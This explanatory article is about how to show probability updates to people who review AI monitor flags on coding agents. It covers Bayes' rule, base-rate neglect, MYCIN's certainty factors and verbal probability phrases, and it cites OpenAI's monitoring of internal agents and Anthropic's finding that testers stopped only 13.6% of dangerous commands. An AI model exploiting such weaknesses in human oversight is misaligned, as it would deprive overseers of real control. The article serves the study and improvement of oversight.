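# How to show probability updates to people who oversee AI systems

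## What is a probability update, and why show one to a reviewer?

A probability update is the change in the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence arrives. Statisticians call the probability before the evidence the prior and the probability after it the posterior. If a smoke alarm sounds, for example, a fire becomes more probable. The size of the increase depends on how often that kitchen catches fire and how often burnt toast sets off the alarm. Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the change. People who estimate it by intuition often get it wrong, sometimes by a factor of five or more, and their errors are regular enough that psychologists have named them.

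People who oversee AI systems now encounter such updates in their ordinary work. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code largely on its own, proposes a change to a company's software. A monitor, usually a second AI system, examines the change and flags it. A person, the reviewer, then has to block the change, investigate it or let it pass. The flag is evidence that makes a fault more probable but not certain. The practical question is what to show the reviewer. Options include a percentage, a phrase such as "probably faulty", a count of past cases, a picture or a list of the evidence. Most research on this question tested doctors, students and users of older expert systems, and very little tested people who review the output of current AI models.

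### What reviewers see now

OpenAI runs a similar pipeline on the coding agents its staff use. A monitor built with GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews an agent's tool use and internal reasoning after the session ends and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a trade-press account of the company's disclosure.

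Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, the help page for a product that scans a company's code for security holes, describes the screen a reviewer sees. Each finding has a title, a severity grade, a location in the code, an account of the problem, the lines that support it, the route an attacker would take, and a passage headed "Why Claude believes it". The reviewer can start a repair or dismiss the finding, for example as a false positive or an accepted risk. Anthropic warns that two scans of the same code can return different results, which is a good reason to treat a finding as evidence, not settled fact.

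No field in that list holds the probability that the finding is real, or how often earlier findings of the same type held up, although a team could work out the latter from its own record of dismissals. Anthropic defines the severity grade by how easily an attacker could exploit the vulnerability and how much damage would follow, assuming the vulnerability exists. The product page, *Claude Security*, mentions "severity and confidence ratings", so some measure of confidence may affect the ranking of the list without having its own field in the finding. As the help page describes it, a reviewer gets a written argument that the finding is real but has to supply the prior from memory.

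European law affects what such a screen must achieve for some systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal class made up of certain sensitive uses and certain regulated products. A code-review tool does not fall into that class merely because a person checks its output. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply a high-risk system so that its overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of writing that bias into the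 statute. Article 14 does not mention errors in reading probabilities, but a reviewer who mistakes a 15% warning for a 90% one has not interpreted the output correctly. The article does not prescribe a format for showing probabilities, so the people who build and deploy the system choose one.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, starts them on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The legislators attributed the delay to technical standards being prepared late and national authorities being set up slowly. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

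### A flagged code change

Suppose 1% of an agent's code changes contain a serious fault. The monitor flags 90% of the faulty changes and 5% of the sound ones. If it flags a change, how probable is it that the change is faulty?

These are made-up figures, with a prior of 1% because that is the base rate, the share of faulty changes in the whole class. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a true alarm by the probability of any alarm at all. With the vertical bar standing for "given":

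P(fault | flag) = P(flag | fault) × P(fault) ÷ [P(flag | fault) × P(fault) + P(flag | sound) × P(sound)]

= (0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99)

= 0.009 ÷ 0.0585 ≈ 0.154

So the posterior is 15.4%, which is much lower than most people expect. It is low because sound changes outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so flagging 5% of the sound changes produces more than five times as many flags as flagging 90% of the faulty ones. Out of 10,000 changes, 585 would be flagged, and 90 of those would be faulty. (Researchers call such counts natural frequencies.) The flag still makes a fault about fifteen times as probable as before. The absence of a flag is also evidence, since it lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.1%.

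The same calculation is shorter in odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1:99, one faulty change for every 99 sound ones. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, here 90% divided by 5%, or 18. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

1:99 × 18 = 18:99, and 18 ÷ (18 + 99) = 15.4%

Horvitz and Heckerman derive the odds form of Bayes' rule in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty* (2014), a paper from the expert-system research of the 1980s that went online much later. They write Bayes' rule for the hypothesis and for its negation, then divide the first equation by the second. The overall probability of the evidence appears in both and cancels, which leaves only the odds before and after the evidence and the ratio between them.

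If a second check with a likelihood ratio of 6 also raises an alarm, the odds go from 18:99 to 108:99, and the probability of a fault rises from 15.4% to 52.2%. (A check that fires on 60% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones has that ratio.) Multiplying this way is valid only if the two checks are conditionally independent, meaning that among faulty changes the first flag makes the second neither more nor less probable, and the same holds among sound changes. If the second check were an exact copy of the first monitor reading the same lines, its alarm would add no information and the probability would stay at 15.4%. When the checks are independent, taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of a likelihood ratio is called the weight of evidence.

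The order of the checks doesn't affect the final probability, but it has a large effect on how big each step looks. If the second check had come first, it would have raised the probability from 1% to 5.7%, an increase of less than five percentage points. Coming second, the same evidence raises it by nearly 37 points. A display that shows the update as "+37 points" therefore mixes the strength of the evidence with the reviewer's starting probability.

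### Three numbers that displays confuse

After the first flag, the example contains three numbers, 90%, 18 and 15.4%, and a screen could present any of them as the monitor's confidence. The easiest way to tell them apart is to change the circumstances and see which numbers change.

| | Original example | Base rate rises to 10% | Monitor also flags 45% of sound changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate: share of faulty changes that the monitor flags | 90% | 90% | 90% |
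| Strength of the evidence: likelihood ratio of a flag | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| Posterior: probability that a flagged change is faulty | 15.4% | 66.7% | 2.0% |

The hit rate stays at 90% throughout, while the probability that the change is faulty, which is what the reviewer wants to know, ranges from 2% to 67%. The hit rate is the share of faulty changes that the monitor flags, and the reviewer does not yet know whether this change is faulty. *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems* (Elsaesser, 2013), another 1980s paper dated by its online release, gives the classic example of confusing the two. A screening test detects 90% of drug users, an employee tests positive, and someone concludes that the employee is 90% likely to be a drug user. A reviewer who sees a monitor labelled "90% accurate" may make the same mistake about a flagged code change.

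Confusing the 18 with the 15.4% is a subtler error, and specialists have made it. Horvitz and Heckerman distinguish how certain a hypothesis is, given everything known so far, from how much one piece of evidence has changed that certainty. The posterior measures the first, and the likelihood ratio measures the second. According to them, two influential medical expert systems collected judgments of certainty and then combined them as though they were judgments of changes in certainty.

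The best decision depends on the posterior and the consequences of each choice. Suppose an investigation takes an hour and always finds the fault if there is one, while a fault that slips through loses twenty hours. Investigating then saves time on average whenever the probability of a fault is above one in twenty, so it is worthwhile at 15.4% but not at 1%. A reviewer who believes the probability is 90% when it is 15.4% may well block every flagged change without investigating, and would then reject about eleven sound changes for every two faulty ones.

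One reason to show the update as well as its result is that different combinations of base rate and evidence can produce the same 15.4%. It could come from a rare fault and strong evidence, as here, or from a fault in one change out of ten and a weak flag with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. Reviewers often know things about the base rate that the monitor's designers did not. If a reviewer knows that 5% of changes to this part of the codebase are faulty, the same flag puts the probability at 48.6%. The reviewer can work that out from the likelihood ratio of 18, but not from the 15.4% alone. The drawback is that reviewers can confuse the two or three numbers on the screen.

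### Moving too far and moving too little

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give the base rate too little weight when specific evidence is available. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran the classic experiment in the early 1970s. They gave people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a file on 100 professionals. They told one group that the file held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. Without a sketch, people correctly used these proportions to estimate the chance that a man was an engineer. When the sketch contained nothing relevant to either profession, both groups ignored the proportions and put the chance at about 50%.

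Training does not reliably prevent this. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual medical example. A mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, and 1% of the women screened have cancer. Only about 7% of those who test positive once have cancer, yet physicians have answered 80%. The problem also occurs outside medicine. Elsaesser gave seven such problems to technical staff at MITRE, an American research organisation, and most of the control group (about fifty people) ignored the prior. He also cites an older finding by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein that people do attend to base rates when they see a series of problems that differ only in the base rate and the reliability of the evidence, but the cases a reviewer sees usually differ in other ways too.

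An AI system can make the habit worse. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people online to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice from an AI tool. One version of the tool had learned from data with far too many dengue cases. Participants who used that version were worse at judging when to rely on it, and its skew and their own neglect of dengue's rarity reinforced each other. The study was small and its participants were lay people. Still, a monitor trained on a balanced mix of faulty and sound code could plausibly have a similar skew when used where faults are rare.

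The opposite error is conservatism, or updating too little. Ward Edwards demonstrated it in the 1960s with bags of poker chips. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. When asked how probable it was that this was the mostly red bag, people typically said between 70% and 80%. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the four extra reds give a likelihood ratio of about 30, and the right answer is 97%.

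People may make both errors because a personality sketch is vivid and seems to settle the matter on its own, whereas twelve poker chips are dull and have to be added up. A code reviewer could easily make both in one afternoon, taking a single eloquent warning for near-certainty and then giving too little weight to five modest signals that together ought to be decisive. A general instruction to "trust the monitor less" would help with the first error but make the second worse.

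### Calibration, reliance and agreement

A good display should make reviewers better at something, and calibration is one of at least two candidates. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a reviewer puts 15% on each of several hundred flagged changes and about 15% of them turn out to be faulty, the reviewer is well calibrated on those changes. A reviewer who put 90% on each of them would be badly calibrated. But calibration isn't enough by itself. If 1% of all changes are faulty, a reviewer who ignores the monitor and puts 1% on every change is perfectly calibrated overall but gives no help in telling faulty changes from sound ones.

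Von Felten and colleagues define appropriate reliance as relying on the AI when it is correct and disregarding it when it is incorrect. This definition suits a monitor that returns a verdict of "faulty" or "sound". It fits less well when the monitor returns a probability, because a monitor that gives a change a 15.4% chance of being faulty has not made a mistake if the change turns out to be sound.

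Acceptance is how often the reviewer goes along with the system's conclusion. Older research often tried to increase it directly, and Elsaesser built his explanations partly to improve "user acceptance". Yet acceptance can be high when both of the other qualities are low, and low when they are high. Suppose each flag on the 585 changes discussed earlier counts as a verdict of "faulty". A reviewer who blocks all of them has an acceptance rate of 100% but wrongly blocks 495 sound changes. A reviewer who investigates every one, blocks the 90 faulty changes and releases the rest has relied on the monitor perfectly, with an acceptance rate of 15%. To separate acceptance from appropriate reliance, researchers need to know the correct answer in each case, and usually also what the person thought before seeing the advice.

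Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command. Nearly all of those approvals may be right, because nearly all the commands may be safe. So the company had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions that each included, partway through, a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. The study did not compare ways of showing a probability, and Anthropic published it in support of an automatic check that it was about to make the default. The testers were also not working on their own code, which may have made them careless. Still, the gap between 97% approval and 13.6% detection is hard to explain by the setting alone. Detection fell with practice, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after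 fifty or more earlier prompts.

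## What do rule-based explanations and certainty factors tell the reader?

A reviewer can check little when a system gives only its conclusion. The designers of expert systems, the rule-based AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s, tried to fix this by printing the reasoning next to the conclusion. The best-known example is MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed meningitis and blood infections and recommended treatment. MYCIN chained together if-then rules, each with a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 for how far the rule's evidence raised or lowered belief in its conclusion. When a doctor asked for an explanation, MYCIN displayed the rules with their certainty factors.

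### The rule that MYCIN printed

*A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) describes MYCIN as the first AI program able to explain its reasoning. A doctor could ask "how" to see the rules that had led to a conclusion. When the program requested another fact about the patient, the doctor could ask "why" to see the rule it was trying to apply.

Elsaesser reprints one of these rules as a doctor would have seen it. The rule has four conditions: the organism is not yet identified for certain, is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped, and is aerobic. If all four hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria.

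A doctor can check the rule's conditions against the laboratory report and dispute whether they support the conclusion. The .8 is harder to interpret. As Elsaesser points out in a footnote, it is the certainty of the rule, not the resulting certainty of the hypothesis. Most people would probably misread it as meaning that the organism is now 80% likely to be one of the enterobacteriaceae. MYCIN's builders assigned the number before this patient arrived, so it would still be .8 if the hospital hardly ever saw these bacteria, or if other rules had already come close to excluding them.

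The rule might contribute less than 0.8 in a given case, because MYCIN also allowed for doubt about the conditions. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) describes the method, which multiplies the certainty of the weakest condition by the rule's own factor. If the laboratory were only 0.7 certain that the organism was a rod, and sure of everything else, the rule would contribute 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

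So the printout listed for the doctor which rules had fired, but not how each had changed the program's belief. Elsaesser made this complaint about most expert systems of the time. He also thought such printouts would reinforce base-rate neglect, because a rule like this one has the same form as the mistaken reasoning in his drug-test example. That seems plausible, but he did not test it. His experiment tested his own verbal explanations of Bayes' rule.

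### How to calculate a certainty factor

Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, who created the certainty factor, defined it in 1975 in terms of probabilities. Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, a paper from 1986 that went online much later, gives the definition in a slightly simplified form:

CF = (posterior − prior) ÷ (1 − prior), if the evidence supports the hypothesis

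CF = (posterior − prior) ÷ prior, if the evidence counts against it

When evidence supports a hypothesis, its certainty factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Proof gets 1, irrelevant evidence gets 0, and disproof gets -1.

In the code-review example, the monitor's flag raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 15.4%, so the flag's certainty factor is 0.144 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.15. If the same monitor examines a part of the codebase where 30% of changes are faulty, its flag raises the probability to 88.5%, and the certainty factor is 0.585 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.84. The likelihood ratio is 18 in both cases. MYCIN's builders gave each rule a fixed certainty factor, but by their own definition that number depends heavily on the base rate.

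The definition also treats evidence for a fault very differently from evidence against one. A flag from the monitor is stronger evidence than silence, since a flag multiplies the odds of a fault by 18 while silence divides them by 9.5. But silence lowers the probability of a fault from 1% to about 0.1%, which is a certainty factor of -0.89, and this makes silence look about six times as strong as a flag.

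When two rules support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines their factors like this:

CF = CF1 + CF2 × (1 − CF1)

The combining formula sensibly lets the second piece of evidence remove its share of the doubt left by the first, but it can give a much lower probability than Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, the second check has a likelihood ratio of 6. On its own, an alarm from that check would raise the probability from 1% to 5.7%, so its certainty factor is 0.048. If both checks raise an alarm, the combined factor is 0.145 + 0.048 × 0.855 = 0.186. Converting that back into a probability gives 0.01 + 0.186 × 0.99, or about 19%, compared with 52% under Bayes' rule.

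The formula gives the right answer if it uses the right number for the second check. Starting from 15.4%, that check raises the probability to 52.2% and removes 43% of the remaining doubt, so the number should be 0.43 instead of 0.048. MYCIN could not make that substitution because it stored one fixed number with each rule. It needed updates to be what Horvitz and Heckerman call modular, meaning that they stay the same whatever evidence came before. The 1975 certainty factor is not modular, even when the two checks are conditionally independent.

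When evidence is mixed, applying certainty factors one at a time by their definition can also give different probabilities depending on the order. In an example of Heckerman's, a hypothesis starts at 40%, one finding has a certainty factor of 0.7 and another has -0.5. Taking the supporting finding first raises the probability to 82% and then lowers it to 41%. Taking the opposing one first lowers it to 20% and then raises it to 76%. A diagnosis shouldn't depend on which test result arrived first, and Shortliffe and Buchanan had made independence from order one of their requirements. They could not derive exact combination formulas from their definition, so they used approximate ones. MYCIN's formula for mixed evidence gives a combined certainty factor of 0.4 here regardless of order, which converts to 64% rather than 41% or 76%.

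### A change in belief, collected as a belief

These calculations use factors derived from probabilities, but MYCIN's builders got theirs by asking medical experts. According to Heckerman, the questions they used while building early versions included "Given E how strongly do you believe in H?" and "How strongly does E confirm H?", where E is the evidence and H the hypothesis. An expert could easily hear these as the same question, but the answer to the first is a posterior, while the answer to the second is closer to an update.

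Horvitz and Heckerman say that posteriors were confused with updates in two medical systems, one of which is MYCIN. Their source for what the experts supplied is a personal communication from a colleague, so that part of their account is less certain than the mathematics.

MYCIN's creators had a reason to think the difference harmless. They pointed out in 1975 that when the prior is close to zero, the certainty factor nearly equals the posterior. For the flagged code change, the two are 0.145 and 0.154 respectively, and no reviewer would care about the gap. Horvitz and Heckerman object that the approximation fails once there is a second piece of evidence. MYCIN assumes that a rule's certainty factor is the same whatever else is known. If the factor also equals the posterior, then the posterior must be the same whatever else is known, so earlier evidence can never have affected it, which defeats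 the purpose of a system for combining evidence.

Suppose half of all changes are faulty, and someone writes a rule about changes submitted on even-numbered days, though the date has nothing to do with faults. An expert asked how strongly she believes that such a change is faulty would correctly answer 0.5. A second useless rule, such as one about the length of the author's surname, would also get 0.5. MYCIN's formula combines these into 0.75, and a third useless rule raises the total to 0.875. The total rises because each answer includes the base rate, and the formula counts it again for each rule.

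A reader of the finished explanation can make the opposite mistake. With the same 50% base rate, a weak warning with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the probability of a fault to 60% and has a certainty factor of 0.2. A reviewer who reads 0.2 as the probability of a fault will think the change is probably sound, even though the warning made a fault more likely.

INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in internal medicine, also had this problem. Its builders asked experts to score from 0 to 5 how strongly to consider a disease as the explanation for a finding. The program then added these scores, as if each one measured a change in belief. Horvitz and Heckerman trace the confusion to philosophy. Rudolf Carnap used "degree of confirmation" both for how probable a hypothesis is and for how much the evidence has raised its probability. Karl Popper objected, and Carnap apologised in the second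 edition of his book for wavering between the two meanings.

Heckerman acknowledges, however, that MYCIN performed as well as experts in the field, and he cites an analysis by Cooper and Clancey in which changing the certainty factors made little difference to its performance. He suggests that handling uncertainty precisely may not have mattered much for its task. I expect this defence to apply better to the program's recommendations than to its explanations. A program can recommend the right antibiotic even when its numbers are badly wrong, but a reviewer who uses those numbers to decide whether an investigation is worth an hour needs them to be roughly right.

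### Heckerman's repair

Heckerman's solution was to keep the requirements and drop the definition. He listed the properties that Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted, such as independence from order and a zero for irrelevant evidence, and looked for probabilistic quantities that had them. He proved that any such quantity must be a function of the likelihood ratio, here written L. The version that fits MYCIN's own combination formulas, which Heckerman sets out in the later article, is:

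CF = (L − 1) ÷ L, if L is 1 or more

CF = L − 1, if L is below 1

For supporting evidence, the new definition makes 1 − CF equal to 1 ÷ L, where L is the likelihood ratio. MYCIN's formula is equivalent to multiplying the values of 1 − CF, so two pieces of evidence give 1 ÷ (L1 × L2). This multiplies the likelihood ratios, as Bayes' rule requires when the evidence is conditionally independent.

In the code-review example, the flag now gets 17/18, or 0.94, and the second check gets 5/6, or 0.83. These combine to 0.991, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 108 and gives the correct 52%.

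The repaired factor also stays put when the base rate changes. For a reader, unfortunately, this is where the trouble starts.

| Share of all changes that are faulty | Probability of a fault after the flag | Certainty factor, 1975 definition | Certainty factor, Heckerman's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.4% | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 66.7% | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 30% | 88.5% | 0.84 | 0.94 |

In the top row, the screen would show 0.94 for a fault whose probability is 15%. The number is correct as a measure of the evidence. But it lies between 0 and 1, has the word "certainty" in its name, and appears next to a conclusion, so a reader is very likely to believe that the change is almost certainly faulty.

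A trained reviewer could recover the likelihood ratio, which is 1 ÷ (1 − CF), and apply it to their own base rate. But rounding makes the recovered ratio imprecise when the evidence is strong, because all strong evidence scores just below 1. A displayed 0.99 could stand for any likelihood ratio from about 67 to 200. At a base rate of 1%, the two ends of that range give probabilities of 40% and 67%. So after both checks had raised an alarm, the reviewer could not tell from the display whether a fault was more likely than not.

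There is no single correct scale either. Heckerman showed that infinitely many satisfy the requirements. One of them, (L − 1) ÷ (L + 1), gives the same flag 0.89 instead of 0.94. Experts can supply this value fairly easily by imagining a prior of 50%, stating the posterior they would hold after seeing the evidence, doubling it and subtracting one. But readers can't interpret a certainty factor unless its formula is printed with it.

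The .8 in MYCIN's printed rule can imply very different probabilities, depending on how it is interpreted. Suppose 10% of the organisms are enterobacteriaceae. Under the 1975 definition, a factor of .8 raises the probability to 82%. Under Heckerman's, it means a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the probability to only 36%. If the expert had stated a posterior, the probability would be 80%. A doctor who read "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" had no way to tell which was meant.

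### Why designers preferred rules

MYCIN's creators recall in their chapter *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that they turned to probability theory first and only gradually rejected a purely probabilistic reading of their weights. Bayesian programs of the period usually assumed that a patient had exactly one of a fixed list of diseases and that symptoms were conditionally independent given the disease. According to Heckerman, MYCIN's model was meant to avoid these assumptions, which were often false.

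An expert could also add a rule without reconsidering all the others. Horvitz and Heckerman, who were critical of the model, grant that modularity makes it easier to collect, maintain and explain knowledge. A rule is short enough to read in a few seconds and specific enough to dispute. A reviewer who sees "the change removes an input check, so suspect a security fault" can open the file and look for the check.

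Many researchers also believed that rules resembled the way experts think. Barr and Feigenbaum wrote in a 1982 handbook, which Elsaesser quotes, that a program based on Bayes' rule could not easily make its calculations comprehensible to outsiders. Twenty years later, Lacave and Díez favoured Bayesian systems but still thought Bayesian reasoning was harder to explain than methods that imitate people. Elsaesser objected that nobody had verified the resemblance between rules and expert thinking. A system that did imitate human experts faithfully would also neglect base rates, as they do.

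The larger difficulty is that a rule leaves out the rest of the situation. This makes it easy to read, but what it omits often matters when the evidence is uncertain. In Heckerman's example, two neighbours telephone Sherlock Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. A rule linking alarms to burglaries, with a certainty factor of 0.99, properly raises his belief that someone has broken in. Then he hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. He should now be surer that the alarm is ringing and less sure that there is a burglar. But the rules make him surer of both, because the earthquake strengthens belief in the alarm, which in turn strengthens belief in the burglary.

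Adding a rule that counts earthquakes as evidence against burglary doesn't solve the problem, because it would lower Holmes's belief in a burglary even if there had been no phone call for the earthquake to explain away. Handling every case correctly would require a separate rule for each combination of observations, and the rules would then no longer be short or independent of one another.

The same problem can occur in code review. "If the tests fail, suspect a fault" is a good rule until the log shows that the test server was down. A modular system that infers failing tests from the outage will then infer a fault from the failing tests. This conclusion is unreasonable, but the reviewer won't find an obviously wrong line in the printout because each rule is reasonable on its own.

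Rules can also count the same evidence more than once. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died in the Chernobyl disaster. If all three came from one source, they deserve much less weight than three independent reports, but the certainty-factor model treats both situations alike. His repair doesn't remove this problem, since it assumes conditional independence from the start. The model needs a stronger assumption than the Bayesian programs it was supposed to improve on. The evidence must be independent given each hypothesis and also given that hypothesis's negation, which is essentially impossible with more than two hypotheses. The assumption can hold when a monitor only has to choose between "faulty" and "sound", but a monitor that has to tell a security hole from a data-loss bug or deliberate sabotage can't rely on it.

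The direction of MYCIN's rules is also a problem. They run from symptom to disease, but Heckerman, citing Kahneman and Tversky, reports that physicians prefer to judge how likely a symptom is given the disease. That judgment is also more stable, just as a monitor's hit rate is more stable than the probability that a flagged change is faulty. An expert who writes a rule from flag to fault therefore has to estimate the less dependable number.

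Shortliffe eventually joined the critics of certainty factors. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe described the model's limits and recommended belief networks, also called Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables with conditional probabilities on their links. This settled a question about calculation but left open whether people who receive advice want to see rules.

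### What doctors and auditors wanted

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians what they would require of a computer that gave medical advice. The physicians rated fifteen requirements from -2 (unimportant) to 2 (important). Being able to explain its decisions ranked first, with an average of 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged -0.45, and never making an error in treatment averaged -0.25. Simulating physicians' thought processes ranked seventh, at 0.64, which only moderately supports the idea that explanations should copy expert reasoning.

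The low scores for perfect accuracy are less alarming than they look, because doctors don't expect perfection from human consultants either, and "never" is a strict standard. The sample is a bigger worry, because 85 of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 were the 41% who replied out of those sampled from Stanford's faculty and affiliated doctors. Teach and Shortliffe warn against generalising with certainty to the whole profession, although later in the same chapter they see no reason why a national survey would produce very different results.

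The survey can't establish their further conclusion that physicians will reject a system that offers advice dogmatically, however accurate it is, because nobody in it accepted or rejected any advice. It was a questionnaire about hypothetical systems, although Lacave and Díez later described it as an experiment which showed that physicians are very reluctant to accept a machine's advice if they don't understand how it was obtained. What people say they need from an adviser can be quite different from what changes their decisions. None of the fifteen items concerned how the system should express its certainty.

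In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) asked twenty practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system that offered three types of explanation. A trace lists the steps the system took, much like MYCIN's printout. A justification gives the grounds for a step, and a strategy explanation describes the overall plan for solving the problem. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

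For a code reviewer, a trace might read "the change matched the rule for missing input checks". A justification would add that without the check, a stranger could send the program a command and have it run. Auditors found justifications more persuasive, probably because a justification gives a reason to believe the rule as well as showing that the system used it. The "Why Claude believes it" passage in Anthropic's security product appears to serve the same purpose.

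But Ye and Johnson measured persuasion. They expected their findings to carry over to other fields where decisions are consequential and hard to verify. A convincing justification for a wrong conclusion would also do the most harm in those fields, and greater acceptance doesn't show that the auditors became better at spotting one. With twenty participants and a simulated system, the study's ranking of the three types is suggestive at best.

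None of these researchers tested how readers interpret the numbers. Teach and Shortliffe asked about attitudes, Ye and Johnson compared kinds of explanation, and Elsaesser compared people who saw his verbal explanations with people who saw none. A simple way to test this directly would be to give one group of reviewers the rule with its certainty factor, give another group the posterior for the same cases, and ask both how probable a fault is. Until someone does that, the claim that certainty factors mislead readers rests on the arithmetic and on the well-documented habit of mistaking a test's hit rate for the probability that its result is right.

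## Can words convey how far a probability has moved?

Doctors reading MYCIN's printed rules had to guess how much a finding had changed the program's degree of belief. In 1987 Elsaesser described a program that expressed such changes in English, for readers who had never studied probability. He believed that people have some sound habits for weighing evidence as well as bad ones, and that the way a problem is presented affects which habits they use. He chose words because a few psychologists had reported that people handle uncertainty better in words than in numbers.

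### How the program chose its words

Elsaesser took his sentence patterns from George Polya, a mathematician who wrote down the informal rules people use to judge when a conjecture has become more believable. Suppose A implies B, and B turns out to be true. A becomes "very little more credible" if B was almost certain anyway, and "very much more credible" if B was hardly credible without A. So a monitor's warning should barely affect a reviewer's opinion if the monitor flags nearly every change, but may affect it a lot if the monitor rarely flags anything.

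Bayes' rule supports Polya here. One way to write it is:

posterior ÷ prior = P(evidence | hypothesis) ÷ P(evidence)

Evidence that was very probable in advance can't multiply the probability of a hypothesis by much more than 1. The monitor in the code-review example flags only 5.85% of all changes, so its flag can make a fault about fifteen times as probable.

The program first turned the prior into one of eleven phrases, from "highly improbable" (1% to 8%) through "fair chance" (46% to 54%) to "almost certain" (91% to 99%). Elsaesser chose eleven, with five on each side of a midpoint, because he assumed that short-term memory holds about five items. The program then chose a sentence template based on how surprising the evidence was. The prototype had two templates, though Elsaesser later thought one would have been enough. To describe the change, the program used one of five phrases for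 increases, from "a bit more likely" to "a great deal more likely", or one of five matching phrases for decreases. Finally, it described the posterior with a phrase from the list of eleven.

The program chose the phrase for the change by calculating posterior ÷ (prior + posterior), a formula from earlier psychological research. The result depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so the program treated a rise from 1% to 5% as much larger than a rise from 91% to 95%. Elsaesser thought this matched how people talk.

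He tried the program on a task from the US Environmental Protection Agency, judging whether new chemicals cause cancer. In one sample, a chemical's structure gives it "not quite an even chance" of being a carcinogen. A positive laboratory test is "quite likely" for chemicals of its class, and the result makes the hypothesis "somewhat more likely, making it highly probable". By his own list, the probability roughly doubled, from about 41% to about 86%, so "somewhat" understates the change.

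The sample may also contain a mistake. If "quite likely" describes how probable the positive result was in advance, as the rule for choosing templates suggests, then that probability was at least 73%. The prior was at most 45%, so the posterior could not exceed 0.45 ÷ 0.73, or 62%, which is only "better than even" on the list. Elsaesser warned that the phrases needed calibrating for each field, so the numbers behind the sample may have been consistent, but a reader who saw only the words could not have checked.

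### Understanding the update or copying the answer

Toxicologists at the agency told Elsaesser that they found the explanations understandable and acceptable. He called this kind of testimony the weakest test of a system. He also ran an experiment using the seven base-rate problems mentioned earlier. Two groups of about fifty technical staff at MITRE answered them by choosing which of five ranges contained the right probability. One group saw only the problems, while the other also saw a generated explanation just before each question, with nothing to draw attention to it.

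The explanation moved answers towards the correct range. Elsaesser published the results only as histograms, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The larger weakness is that each explanation stated the posterior in words, so someone who read "highly probable" could pick a high range without following the reasoning.

Elsaesser argued that people who gave the correct answer with the explanation in front of them might be said to understand the inference, but they could also have copied the answer. Testing a third group who saw only the final phrase would have helped to distinguish understanding from copying. If that group had done equally well, the description of the update would have added nothing. He could also have asked people what the answer would be if the condition were ten times rarer. Copying is still useful to a reviewer, who needs the posterior. But if copying accounts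 for the improvement, "15%" would work as well and take less space.

### What "somewhat more likely" means

Elsaesser borrowed his formula for choosing the phrase, and he soon tested it against what people say. In *How much more probable is "much more probable"?*, a 1989 paper that went online much later, Elsaesser and Henrion (2013) asked MITRE staff to describe changes in the probability of an unnamed "Event A". Nineteen people gave usable answers, covering 747 pairs of probabilities. For each pair, they chose "a little", "somewhat", "quite a bit" or "a great deal", followed by "more likely" or "less likely".

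The researchers compared three rules people might be following. Each rule holds a different quantity fixed at the boundary between two phrases, and which changes count as alike depends on the rule.

| Rule | Quantity that decides the phrase | Rise from 1% to 5% | Rise from 91% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Posterior ÷ prior | 5 | 1.04 |
| Fixed difference | Posterior − prior | 4 points | 4 points |
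| Fixed odds ratio | Posterior odds ÷ prior odds | 5.2 | 1.9 |

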